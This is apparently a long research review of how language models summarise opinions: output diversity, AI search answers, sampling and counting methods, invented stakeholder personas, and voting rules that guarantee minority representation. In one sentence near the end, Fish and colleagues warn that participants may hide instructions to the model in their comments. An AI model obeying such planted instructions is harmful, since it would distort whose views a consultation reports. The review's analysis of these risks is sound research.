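If knowledge collapse were well under way, newer models might give a narrower range of answers than older ones. Wright and colleagues tested this with 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims. A program grouped claims with the same meaning, and the researchers calculated the effective number of claims, using the same formula as for the effective number of views.

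In three of the four model families tested, newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen. The largest increases from one generation to the next were in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is good evidence that models' output has not been narrowing steadily.

However, every system was less varied than a simple web search, measured by the text of up to 40 pages that Google returned for the name of the topic. Averaged over the topics, the search text contained an effective 3,110 claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not collect enough search results to match the models' samples fully.

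The gap's effect on readers is less clear. Few people open 40 pages, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways. The comparison shows how much variety each source could supply to a whole population, not how much one person gets from it. The models Wright and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

Letting models retrieve web pages before answering raised the effective number of claims by about 657, from an average of about 940 when they relied on memory. Topics connected with the United States gained more than those connected with many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. Across countries, the gain correlated at 0.73 with the variety of the pages retrieved. Wright and colleagues warn that the gain could disappear if those pages became mostly AI-written, the situation *RAG Collapse* simulates.

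Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones had about 219 more effective claims and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Or small models may make more mistakes. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so ten different wrong dates for a battle would count as greater diversity. Checking a sample of the rarer claims for accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

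A higher total also doesn't show whose knowledge it includes. For topics from eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims, in English, with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. A reader who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is therefore likely to get the version found in English-language sources.

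### What Washington Post readers saw

The best evidence on what people receive, rather than what models can produce, comes from a field experiment at The Washington Post. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned 10,922 of them to see an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. The others saw only the usual results. Both groups searched the same archive.

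A program sorted the articles into 58 topics. The researchers defined shared information as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. They counted each article a reader opened and each AI answer on a reader's screen as one unit of consumption.

| Measure | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Information on other topics per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
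| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, whole group | 41.1% | 36.7% |

Readers consumed 69% more shared information, so they had more in common. But their consumption of everything else rose by 95%, so shared information fell from about 50% of the total to about 46%, and their attention became less concentrated. Readers also searched 29% more often, and each search showed them another answer.

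This counts against the fear that AI answers must push everybody towards the same few subjects. But the change across the whole group was small, about two effective topics out of 44, and it depends on how much weight an answer on the screen is given, since the researchers don't know how much of each answer people read. When only the articles people opened are counted, the average reader's attention was no less concentrated with AI answers than without them, and shared topics reached slightly fewer readers (35.1% against 36.9%). The group's reading as a whole was still less concentrated.

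The researchers also inferred each answer's topics, by averaging the topics of the articles it cited and giving each article equal weight. An answer that cites five articles but takes nearly everything from one of them would seem broader than it is. The findings on concentration held when the researchers measured the answers' content in other ways, which is somewhat reassuring.

The experiment's most important limit here is that it measured the range of topics rather than the range of opinions. An answer about tariffs counts as an answer about trade whether it reports both sides or only one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can cover a broad range of topics and still favour particular accounts or hide disagreement. Every article also came from one newspaper, so the experiment can't show what happens when a system chooses among publishers. When systems do choose, their citations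 of news outlets tend to be more concentrated than web traffic.

### One model or several

If shared reliance is the problem, an obvious remedy is to use a wider variety of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a version of this idea on a different problem, model collapse. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and shared out as training data for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds.

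A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. A set of four models had the best average performance over the full ten rounds. A set of sixteen started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved over time. The best number of models rose as the researchers counted more rounds. Hodel and West hypothesize that models with different weaknesses correct one another's errors. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round also slowed the decline, though the number of models mattered more.

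The results held in two model families and became stronger with somewhat larger models, but even those had only about 350 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Leading commercial models probably have thousands of times as many. The experiment also made the models differ by giving them random parts of the same text. Commercial models learn from heavily overlapping parts of the internet, so if a reader consults three of them, all three may leave out the same view.

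Hodel and West judged performance by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity doesn't show how many views the models can still express, despite the word "epistemic" in the paper's title. It is also an average, so losing a rare view would hardly change it.

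## Changing the summariser so that more views survive

Changing one summariser may be easier than consulting several. Fairly small changes include hiding publishers' names, asking for equal attention and summarising in stages. Developers can also control which opinions the model reads, how it combines them and what it looks for before writing.

### Choosing what the model reads

Suppose the council's model can read only 12 of the 100 letters about the street closure. Twelve letters drawn at random would include no opponents about 13% of the time. Drawing a set number from each group removes this risk, but someone has to choose the numbers.

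| | In favour | Conditional | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Proportional sample | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal quota | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A careful model might summarise the proportional sample as "Most residents support the closure, some only if disabled drivers keep their access, and a few are opposed." It might summarise the equal-quota sample as "Residents are evenly divided between support, conditional support and opposition", which is accurate for that sample but not for the full set of letters.

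The equal quota lets the model read more of what a small group has to say. If one of the 15 opponents mentions ambulances, the model has a 27% chance of reading that letter under the equal quota and 13% under the proportional rule. But the model is less likely to read an unusual point made by one of the 60 supporters, with a 7% chance under the equal quota and 12% under the proportional rule. The council could get both benefits by giving the model the equal sample and, separately, the true counts.

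*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) uses the proportional rule. Its system first labels every opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic. The simplest of its three sampling methods ranks the opinions by how often they use the main topics' keywords, then works down the list, skipping any opinion that would take a sentiment, emotion or topic over its quota. At each step, the slowest method weighs every remaining opinion's relevance against how close it would bring the sample's mix to that of the whole collection.

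They tested the methods on product reviews, hotel reviews and posts about the 2024 US election, with GPT-5 writing the summaries. Samples of 20 opinions chosen by the methods matched the topics of the full collection with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.57 for random samples. The resulting summaries had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.87 to GPT-5's summary of the full collection, compared with 0.77 for random samples. The model also read about 97.5% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words), but this was because it read only 20 opinions, and random samples reduced the number slightly more.

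The similarity scores use GPT-5's summary of everything as the correct answer. If that summary leaves out a rare view, a sample that also leaves it out may score better than one that includes it.

Rounding can also exclude small topics. A topic raised in 2% of opinions is due 0.4 of a place in a sample of 20. The simplest method rounds this down to zero and rejects every opinion on that topic, whereas a random sample would include at least one about a third of the time. A minimum quota of one per topic would fix this but take a few places from the larger topics.

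### Matching search results to the spread of opinion

A search system needs to balance its sample for each new question. *WARP* describes a way to do this for reviews. Before anyone asks a question, a language model records which topics each review discusses and rates the opinion on each one using a seven-point scale, from strongly negative to strongly positive. When someone asks what guests think of a hotel's breakfast, the system retrieves the 200 closest matches and can search again for any part of the scale that is underrepresented. In the main version, it then discards reviews that don't discuss breakfast and builds the final set one review at a time, always adding the one that brings the mix of opinions closest to that of the whole collection.

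The system measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the scale. Suppose the street letters run from opposed through conditional to in favour. At each of the two boundaries between neighbouring positions, we compare the share of letters below the boundary with the share of the summary below it, then add up the differences. The summary with four supporting sentences, one conditional and none opposed scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The summary with two supporting, two conditional and one opposed scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The two tied on total variation distance, but the first scores worse on Wasserstein distance because it replaces opponents with people at the other end of the scale.

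The researchers tested 156 questions on three collections of reviews. The table gives the average distance from the true mix, where one step on the seven-point scale counts as 10. The diversity method chooses reviews with widely spread opinions but doesn't aim for any particular mix. The last column shows the version of WARP that suited each collection.

| Reviews | Ordinary retrieval | Diversity method | WARP |
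|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon seller forums | 10.3 | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| Hotels | 13.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Cars | 13.3 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Some of this improvement comes from removing irrelevant reviews. Only 40% of the hotel reviews that ordinary retrieval selected discussed the topic, and removing the rest cut the error by 46%. Balancing the opinions then cut the remaining error by 63%. Selection takes less than a third of a second, but a model has to label every review beforehand.

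The effect on the finished answers was smaller. Five language models compared pairs of answers, each written from five reviews. By majority vote, WARP's answers beat those from ordinary retrieval on 51 questions, lost on 8 and tied on 97. The paper's headline figure of 86% excludes the ties. Some ties arose because a model's choice changed when the two answers swapped places, so a tie doesn't always mean the answers were equally good.

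The researchers then gave the judges the true mix of opinion and told them to reward proportional accuracy. WARP's answers won 34% of all comparisons with ordinary retrieval, and the diversity method's won 26%. Answers based on an exactly proportional sample won 35%, so WARP did almost as well as it could. But when the judges had to reward the number of viewpoints covered, WARP won 38% and the diversity method 35%. Much of WARP's advantage therefore depends on accepting proportionality as the standard of fairness.

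The test provides little evidence about rare opinions, because the researchers chose topics on which at least 10% of the reviews took the less common side. Matching the balance of views in the collection also preserves any imbalance in who contributed to it, including one caused by a campaign.

### Combining opinions by a rule

A balanced input doesn't guarantee a balanced summary. *PerSphere* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 1,000 questions, each with two opposing claims and several distinct arguments on each side. On the harder questions, retrieving 20 documents instead of 10 raised the share of arguments the documents covered from 69% to 77%, but the rating of GPT-4-Turbo's summaries fell slightly, from 6.20 to 6.04 out of 10. Even when the model received exactly the right documents, its summaries scored only 7.33.

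Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) therefore use a program, rather than the model that writes the summary, to combine opinions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first reads each film review and records whether it is positive or negative about seven aspects, such as the plot and the visuals. The program then considers all 128 possible combinations of positive and negative, and picks the one that differs least from the reviews overall. Finally, a language model turns this combination into sentences and then a paragraph, without seeing the reviews.

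The researchers compared this with giving the model all the reviews and asking it to combine them. They used 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each summary out of 10 for how clearly it showed disagreements between critics.

| Writing model | Model combines the reviews | Rule combines the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
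| Qwen 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The rule made the small Llama models far better, partly because without it they sometimes wrote programming instructions instead of a summary. But it made GPT-5 clearly worse. This suggests the method is mainly useful for people who have to use small models, perhaps because they can't send private responses to an outside company.

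A more basic flaw is that the rule amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, although the paper presents the method as an alternative to majority voting. The rule adds up the disagreements on each aspect, so the program can settle every aspect separately. Suppose 60 critics like the plot and 40 dislike it. The verdict "good plot" disagrees with 40 critics and "bad plot" disagrees with 60, so the program chooses "good plot". The writing model receives no information about the 40 critics who disliked it.

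Such summaries scored well for showing disagreement, but GPT-4.1 may have based those scores on the wrong kind of contrast. The printed examples contrast strong performances with a weak plot, and none reports that critics disagreed about the same aspect.

The rule could misrepresent the views in a consultation such as the street letters. Eighty-five people support the closure in some form and 15 oppose it, so support wins. Only the 25 conditional supporters mention access for disabled drivers, and the program ignores people who are silent on a point, so access wins by 25 to 0. The resulting summary, that residents want the closure with access for disabled drivers, would omit the opponents and attribute to the 60 unconditional supporters a condition they never asked for. Passing the full tally to the writing model, instead of only the winner, would avoid both mistakes.

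### Making the model count first

A simpler approach needs no training, only a few extra words in the prompt. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tell the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They took the idea from psychology, where researchers have found that people reason better about "15 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

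They tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided, and the rest were split 75/25 one way or the other. On Zhang and colleagues' test, which fails a summary if it gives any group too small a share, the results for reviews were modest:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini failures | Llama 8B failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 54.7% | 57.2% |
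| "Be fair" | 54.7% | 59.3% |
| Count first | 53.3% | 62.2% |
| Count first, step by step | 51.4% | 56.7% |

Telling GPT-4o-mini to be fair made no difference, much like the instruction to give all speakers equal attention. Telling it to count the positive and negative reviews first helped a little, especially when it was also told to think step by step. Llama 8B did worse when told only to count first, and in the paper's example it skipped the counting. A larger Llama model began correctly with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative."

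On the tweets, the failure rate stayed very close to 66.7% with nearly every model and prompt. Exactly two thirds of the sets were lopsided, so probably almost every lopsided set failed and almost every balanced set passed. If so, this test was too coarse to detect an improvement.

Another measure classifies each sentence of the summary and compares the mix with that of the source. When most of the reviews were positive, counting step by step reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.13 to 0.10. When most were negative, the error was much larger and hardly changed, falling from 0.45 to 0.44. This suggests that the model's summaries lean towards praise, and that counting does little to correct this when most reviews are negative.

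The summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts in the prompt. Huang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since most users don't know the counts. But a government department that has already assigned every response to a theme can get them from an ordinary program, which counts more reliably than a language model. A shopper with a page of unsorted reviews may not have the counts, so the counting prompt is reasonable to try.

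### Searching for missing sides before writing

Longer reports leave more room for minority views, but the system still has to find them. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) describes the steps followed by STORM, a 2024 system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. STORM finds Wikipedia articles on related subjects and groups their section headings to suggest perspectives on the new subject. For each perspective, one copy of a model asks questions while another searches for documents and answers. With the default settings of three perspectives, three turns each and three searches per turn, STORM can run 27 searches before it writes an outline and fills in the sections.

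Because the perspectives come from existing Wikipedia articles, a side of the argument that those articles neglect may not get its own conversation. A misunderstanding at this stage also affects everything that follows. *RAPID* (2025), which compares a newer system with STORM, gives the example of an album called *Vultures 1*. STORM confused it with the birds and produced perspectives on animals. Volunteers in the same study read articles on 20 topics and rated STORM's lower for relevance, at 3.75 against 4.25 for the newer system.

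*FrankenReport* (2026) tries to make STORM use less computing by predicting which sections would benefit from more searching and revision. The savings could be large, but a short section on an unpopular view would get too little searching and revision if the predictor undervalued it.

*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) looks for missing views more directly. Its system writes a first answer and lists the views in it. The model then names a view that the answer doesn't cover, and the system searches the web for evidence on it, favouring pages unlike those it has already used. It writes another answer from that view, checks that the new answer still addresses the question, and repeats the process.

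This roughly doubled the diversity of answers on two collections of open-ended questions, compared with prompting the model directly, with little loss of quality. Hu and colleagues also found that retrieving more varied documents was not enough by itself, because the model kept writing similar answers. This finding agrees with the results from PerSphere.

Their measures mainly compare several answers to the same question. The set may be diverse even if each answer argues for one view, so a reader who sees only one answer gains little unless the system merges them. The method also relies on the model to generate the missing views. The model could easily produce the main objection to a street closure, but it has no way to infer that one resident's stairlift engineer needs to park outside. The method also doesn't estimate how many people hold each view, so it is open to the false-balance objection.

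Tests of this kind of writing are still at an early stage. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that writes one summary for each side of a news topic and a third that merges them. The paper states that no established benchmark exists for this task. *Super Research* (2026) proposes scoring long reports on whether their certainty and balance of evidence match the actual state of the debate, as recorded in advance in a map of the research.

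### Speaking for people who are absent

All these methods work from opinions that somebody has written down. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried to add views that nobody in the room had expressed. Their tool transcribes a discussion and has GPT-4o invent three people who would be affected by the decision but are not taking part. Each has a name, a job, political leanings and a life story. The tool then writes what each one would disagree with, what they would find missing and a question they might ask.

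Nineteen students used the tool for half an hour during a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. They had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and the group included no sceptics, staff or local businesses. The students rated the tool 6.16, apparently out of 7, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. After hearing from an invented small-business owner, two groups wrote questions about the effects on small firms for an expert panel. But most of the tool's questions went unused, and some students found them too general.

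The students' self-reported empathy for people who disagreed with them also rose by 0.68 of a point. There was no control group, and the students had spent the day in other discussions, so the tool may not have caused the increase. A fairer test would compare the tool with a facilitator who simply asks, "Who isn't here, and what would they say?"

The main objection is that language models caricature the groups they imitate. Fulay and Roy cite research that found this, and other research that found models predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately. They may have added to the problem by instructing the model to include at least one persona with little interest in sustainability and not to be too polite. They did not ask any real business owners or campus staff whether the personas spoke for them. One student warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting people,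 and suggested it list missing points without inventing characters to make them.

That suggestion seems right for consultations too. An official could use such a list to decide whom to invite, or to search the responses for a point the draft summary omits. But putting an invented view into the summary would mislead readers, however plausible it sounded.

### Who decides what counts as a view

Whoever groups the opinions affects each view's fair share and can also keep a view from reaching the model. Suppose an analyst sorts the street letters into "for" and "against", puts the conditional group with the supporters, and draws six letters from each side. In about 11% of draws, all six "for" letters will come from people who support the closure without conditions, so the model will receive a sample that looks balanced but doesn't mention disabled drivers.

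The experiments contain less obvious cases. WARP's scale has no category for mixed opinions, so the system files them as neutral. A resident who strongly supports the closure, but only with access for disabled drivers, could be grouped with people who don't care either way. The counting prompt names its two categories in advance, and the film method can't report a complaint outside its seven aspects.

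Marozzo and Iannicelli provide some evidence of how much the categories matter. When they balanced their samples by sentiment alone, the topic score was 0.56, about the same as for random samples. An equal mix of praise and complaint can still miss much of what people are praising or complaining about. Adding topics raised the score to 0.66, and adding emotions raised it to 0.68. By comparison, their three sampling methods differed by at most 0.03.

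More categories aren't always better. A sample of 20 can't hold 60 kinds of opinion, and quotas for very small groups round to zero. Finer labels also give the classifier more chances to misclassify a letter. Selection rules with guarantees avoid some of these problems by using people's votes instead of an analyst's labels, but most consultations collect only text.

A ministry could check its grouping by sorting the same responses in two ways and comparing the summaries. If a view appears in one summary but not the other, somebody should read the original responses. The ministry could also keep a category for responses that fit no group and have a person read all of them, since a new objection is likely to appear there first.

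## Choosing statements by voting rules that protect groups

An organiser can treat the summary as a small committee that the participants elect, instead of letting a model write it freely. Each of the *n* participants approves of some statements, and a voting rule uses these approvals to choose *k* statements for the summary. A group is any set of people who approve of the same statement, so nobody has to sort the opinions into categories first.

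Picking the statements with the most approvals would protect only the majority. Of the 100 people who wrote about the street closure, 60 support it outright, so their statements could fill all five places. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have developed rules that prevent this.

### What justified representation guarantees

Justified representation, which Stray and colleagues suggested as a cutoff, is the most basic of these rules. For *n* people and a summary of *k* statements, it requires that if at least *n/k* people all approve of one statement, at least one of them must approve of something in the summary. With five statements, the threshold is 20 people, so the 15 opponents fall short. With seven, it drops to about 14.3, so if everyone approves only of statements from their own side, the summary must include at least one of the opponents' statements.

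This is a weak guarantee. A single opponent who likes the sentence about disabled drivers is enough to satisfy the rule, even if the other 14 approve of nothing in the summary. The rule also guarantees a large group no more than a small one. A five-statement summary with one statement for the 60 supporters and four for the 25 conditional supporters would pass. In real data, a few popular statements are often enough to satisfy the rule. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites research in which one or two out of eight typically did so, leaving about three quarters of the summary unconstrained.

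### Giving larger groups their share

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger rule called balanced justified representation. It requires that the *n* people can be divided equally among the *k* chosen statements so that no group of *n/k* people has a valid objection. A group has a valid objection if all its members approve of the same statement but none of them is assigned to a statement they approve of.

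With five statements, 20 people are assigned to each. A summary with one supporting statement now fails, because 40 supporters are assigned to statements they don't approve of. Two supporting statements would still leave 20 supporters in that position, just enough for an objection, so the summary needs at least three. The table gives the minimum number of statements for each side.

| Statements | Threshold | Justified representation (for / conditional / against) | Balanced version |
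|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 1 |

The balanced version leaves one place open in each case. With five statements, that place could go to the opponents or to a fourth supporting statement, so even this stronger rule allows the 4/1/0 summary that most people would find unfair.

The full definition uses ratings instead of approval, which discourages bland statements. Suppose a summary of two people's views has room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two vague statements 2. Rules that add up each person's ratings select the vague pair, which gives each person a total of 4 instead of 3. The balanced rule selects the specific pair, because it counts only how well one statement represents each person. This suits a consultation, where officials need to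 know what people think and not just what they would accept.

### Letting a model write the candidates

Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice, a method that does not need the fixed list of candidates an election normally requires. A language model writes new statements and predicts how each participant would rate them, and a voting procedure selects which statements to keep.

To choose five statements for 100 people, the model first looks for a statement that makes the lowest rating within some group of 20 people as high as possible. The procedure adds this statement to the summary and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It then repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until nobody is left.

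Fish and colleagues prove that if the model does both jobs perfectly, the result always satisfies balanced justified representation. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those the participants wrote. To see why, suppose 20 people would all rate some other statement "excellent". All 20 are still available at the start of the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside, so the model could choose their statement. It must choose one that at least 20 people rate just as highly, so the person set aside also has an "excellent" statement, and the group has no objection.

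No model does both jobs perfectly, and a model may also be unable to read everybody's opinions at once. If it could read only 16 people's opinions at a time in this example, no procedure could guarantee even the basic rule in every case. The cases where the guarantee fails involve contrived patterns of opinion. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on how many people took part. But the sample size in the theorem grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements in the summary multiplies the sample size by at least 16.

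### A test on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024. They had 100 US residents write about abortion and rate five example statements. GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at finding 20 people who could agree on one, so they mostly used a clustering program to find such groups. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale and put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time.

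Three of the final five statements supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements and five more that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

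| | Voting procedure | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with an objection (20 needed) | 5 | 9 |

The voting procedure did slightly better on every measure, but the simple request also did well, and the test covered only one topic and 100 raters. Each person was matched to a statement that suited them, so the figure of 84 doesn't mean that 84 people liked the whole summary. The researchers looked for objections only among the statements on the other list, so they can't rule out a better statement that neither list contained.

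*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), the sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, allows for imperfect models by proving a weaker guarantee, in which errors in the predicted ratings count double. If predictions could be wrong by up to one point, the guarantee would loosen by two, the difference between "excellently" and "well" on the abortion scale. GPT-4o's average error was nearly one point, so its largest errors must have been bigger. The guarantee for a real summary is therefore much looser than the original theorem suggests.

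### Comparing rules on the same opinions

An organiser can also apply a voting rule to statements that participants wrote themselves, which avoids rewording. Hafid and colleagues compared several such rules on answers that groups of 105 to 307 Americans gave to six questions about protests. They focused on the two most divisive questions.

One rule chose the most approved statements. Another, called bridging, scored each statement by its lowest approval rate in any political group, to favour statements approved across groups. If 80% of the street closure's supporters, 90% of its conditional supporters and 60% of its opponents want better buses, a statement calling for better buses scores 60%. "Keep the street open to cars" scores zero if no supporter of the closure approves of it, however strongly the opponents feel. Bridging is a sensible way to find common ground, but it can hide the disagreement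 that a council most needs to know about.

The results fit this reasoning, though no rule was best on every measure. When the most approved statements were chosen, the number of people left without any statement they approved of was about the same as with random choice, or higher. Bridging did better, but usually not as well as the two forms of justified representation, and it requires participants to reveal their politics. With two or three statements, the best rule was typically the researchers' own, which adds a preference for varied statements to the balanced rule. With longer lists, a rule that aimed only at variety sometimes represented more people than either form of justified representation.

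One reason for caution is that each participant had voted on only a few statements, so a program had predicted the missing votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar results with complete votes, but their groups had five people with five opinions, too few to need much summarizing. The cutoff they report for near-duplicates is also puzzling, because two statements could meet it even if 80% of people voted differently on them. This makes the findings on repetition hard to interpret.

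### Checking a finished summary

The same rules can test an existing summary. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) examined 12 sessions in which members of the public proposed questions for an expert panel, and moderators chose which ones to ask. They assumed that people prefer questions similar to their own, and measured similarity with embeddings. They looked for the largest group whose members would all have been better served by one question that the moderators left out.

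The moderators' choices failed justified representation in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst case, the moderators chose 11 questions for 293 people, so a group of 27 was large enough to be guaranteed one, but the largest group with an objection had about 60 people. Averaged over 100 attempts, lists written by GPT-4o did better than the moderators' in ten sessions but still failed in three.

De and colleagues also used an optimising program to choose the most representative list from the participants' own questions. The program's list beat the best of GPT-4o's 100 lists in six sessions, tied in three and lost in three. A summary in people's own words can therefore be at least as representative as one in a model's words. However, the researchers chose and graded both kinds of list using the same similarity scores, which favours them over the moderators' choices. They had no way to ask the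 participants which questions they would have preferred, and a moderator may have had other good reasons for choosing a question, such as whether the experts could answer it.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) uses imaginary money to measure who lost out, which a pass or a fail doesn't show. Each chosen statement costs one unit, and only people who approve of it can pay. A person's budget is what they spend plus what they have left, and the people who approve of an unchosen statement can't have more than one unit left between them. If explaining the summary requires giving some people much larger budgets than others, those people had more influence on it.

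The summary with one statement for the 60 supporters and four for the 25 conditional supporters passed the basic rule, but the method rejects it as unbalanced. The conditional supporters must pay 0.16 each, while the supporters pay 0.017 each and can have at most another 0.017 left over, so each supporter has about a fifth as much influence. However, the method would accept the 4/1/0 summary. The 15 opponents could each have 0.067 left over, the same amount that each supporter spends, so by this measure the opponents had equal influence but were too few to buy a statement.

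Boehmer and colleagues tried the method on 75 suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. An older extractive program, not a language model, had picked ten of them as a summary. Infrastructure and transit made up 21% of the suggestions but none of the summary, while urban planning and the environment made up 16% of the suggestions and half of the summary. If everyone had had equal influence, each person's budget would have been about 0.13. Their main method gave an average of 0.12 to people who wrote about infrastructure and 0.25 to those who wrote about planning. It also picked out specific neglected requests, such as better traffic flow and internet service.

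This result is promising, but it comes from one small example. An average of 0.12 is barely below 0.13, so the excess influence of others stood out more. The approvals came from embeddings, which can match a suggestion to its opposite. Checking an abstractive summary would also require finding out who approves of each newly written sentence.

### What happens to a minority in one agreed statement

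The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), instead aims to produce a single statement that a whole group can accept. Participants first write their opinions. One language model drafts many possible group statements, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several candidates, which the participants rank themselves. They then criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for a final vote.

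The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than that. Letting people criticise a draft therefore seems to help those it neglected. However, the system's statements and the human mediators' did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority position, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

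The researchers measured these weights by using embeddings to estimate which mix of participants' opinions came closest to the final statement. A statement could score well on this measure by mentioning the minority's concerns while rejecting its conclusion. The groups were also small. One dissenter in a group of five is 20% of it and can criticise the draft directly, a much stronger position than that of 200 people in a consultation of 10,000.

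Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that these results hold only on average. The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement will win if a slight majority prefers it to the others.

One proposal is to give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 30% of participants can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The 15 opponents of the street closure could therefore block a statement that they all put in roughly the worst 15%, such as one calling them selfish. They could not block a mild statement in favour of the closure, or require the summary to mention them. The veto also depends on what the model tends to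 write, because the opponents may be unable to block a bad statement if the model rarely drafts anything they like better.

In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups would have vetoed. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, but not when the model was poorly matched to the population. Chooi and colleagues did not test the veto with real participants.

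Tessler and colleagues accept that an organiser could choose a voting rule that gives minorities more weight. A deeper objection is to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus, and the critic Volpe thinks optimising for it may conflict with genuine deliberation.

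An agreed statement is useful to a group that has to act together, but it can mislead as a record of a consultation. All 100 letter-writers might accept "Any change to the street must protect access for disabled drivers", yet a council that read only this would not learn that 15 of them want no closure at all. A list of separate statements can report both the agreement and the opposition to closure. It can also come with a formal guarantee. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) found such a guarantee in only one method of this kind, generative social choice.

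### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees depend on how accurately the model predicts approvals. If it is worse at predicting what people with unusual opinions would accept, it may predict that they approve of a statement they would reject, and the rule will treat them as represented. Fish and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and also warn that participants may hide instructions to the model in their comments.

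As a safeguard, they propose that participants vote on one another's statements and on the model's list. The organiser would adopt the list only if no group of *n/k* people has a valid objection based on a statement that a participant wrote. This is a good check, but it requires a second round of participation, and most consultations ask people to write in only once.

Even when the approvals are accurate, very small groups remain unprotected. A group with 2% of the participants needs a list of 50 statements to be guaranteed a place. The rules also give no extra weight to evidence, so the one letter with traffic counts is treated like any other. A campaign can gain a place by numbers alone. If 25 more people sent identical letters about the street, the total would rise to 125 and the threshold to 25, so the campaign would be guaranteed one of the five statements.

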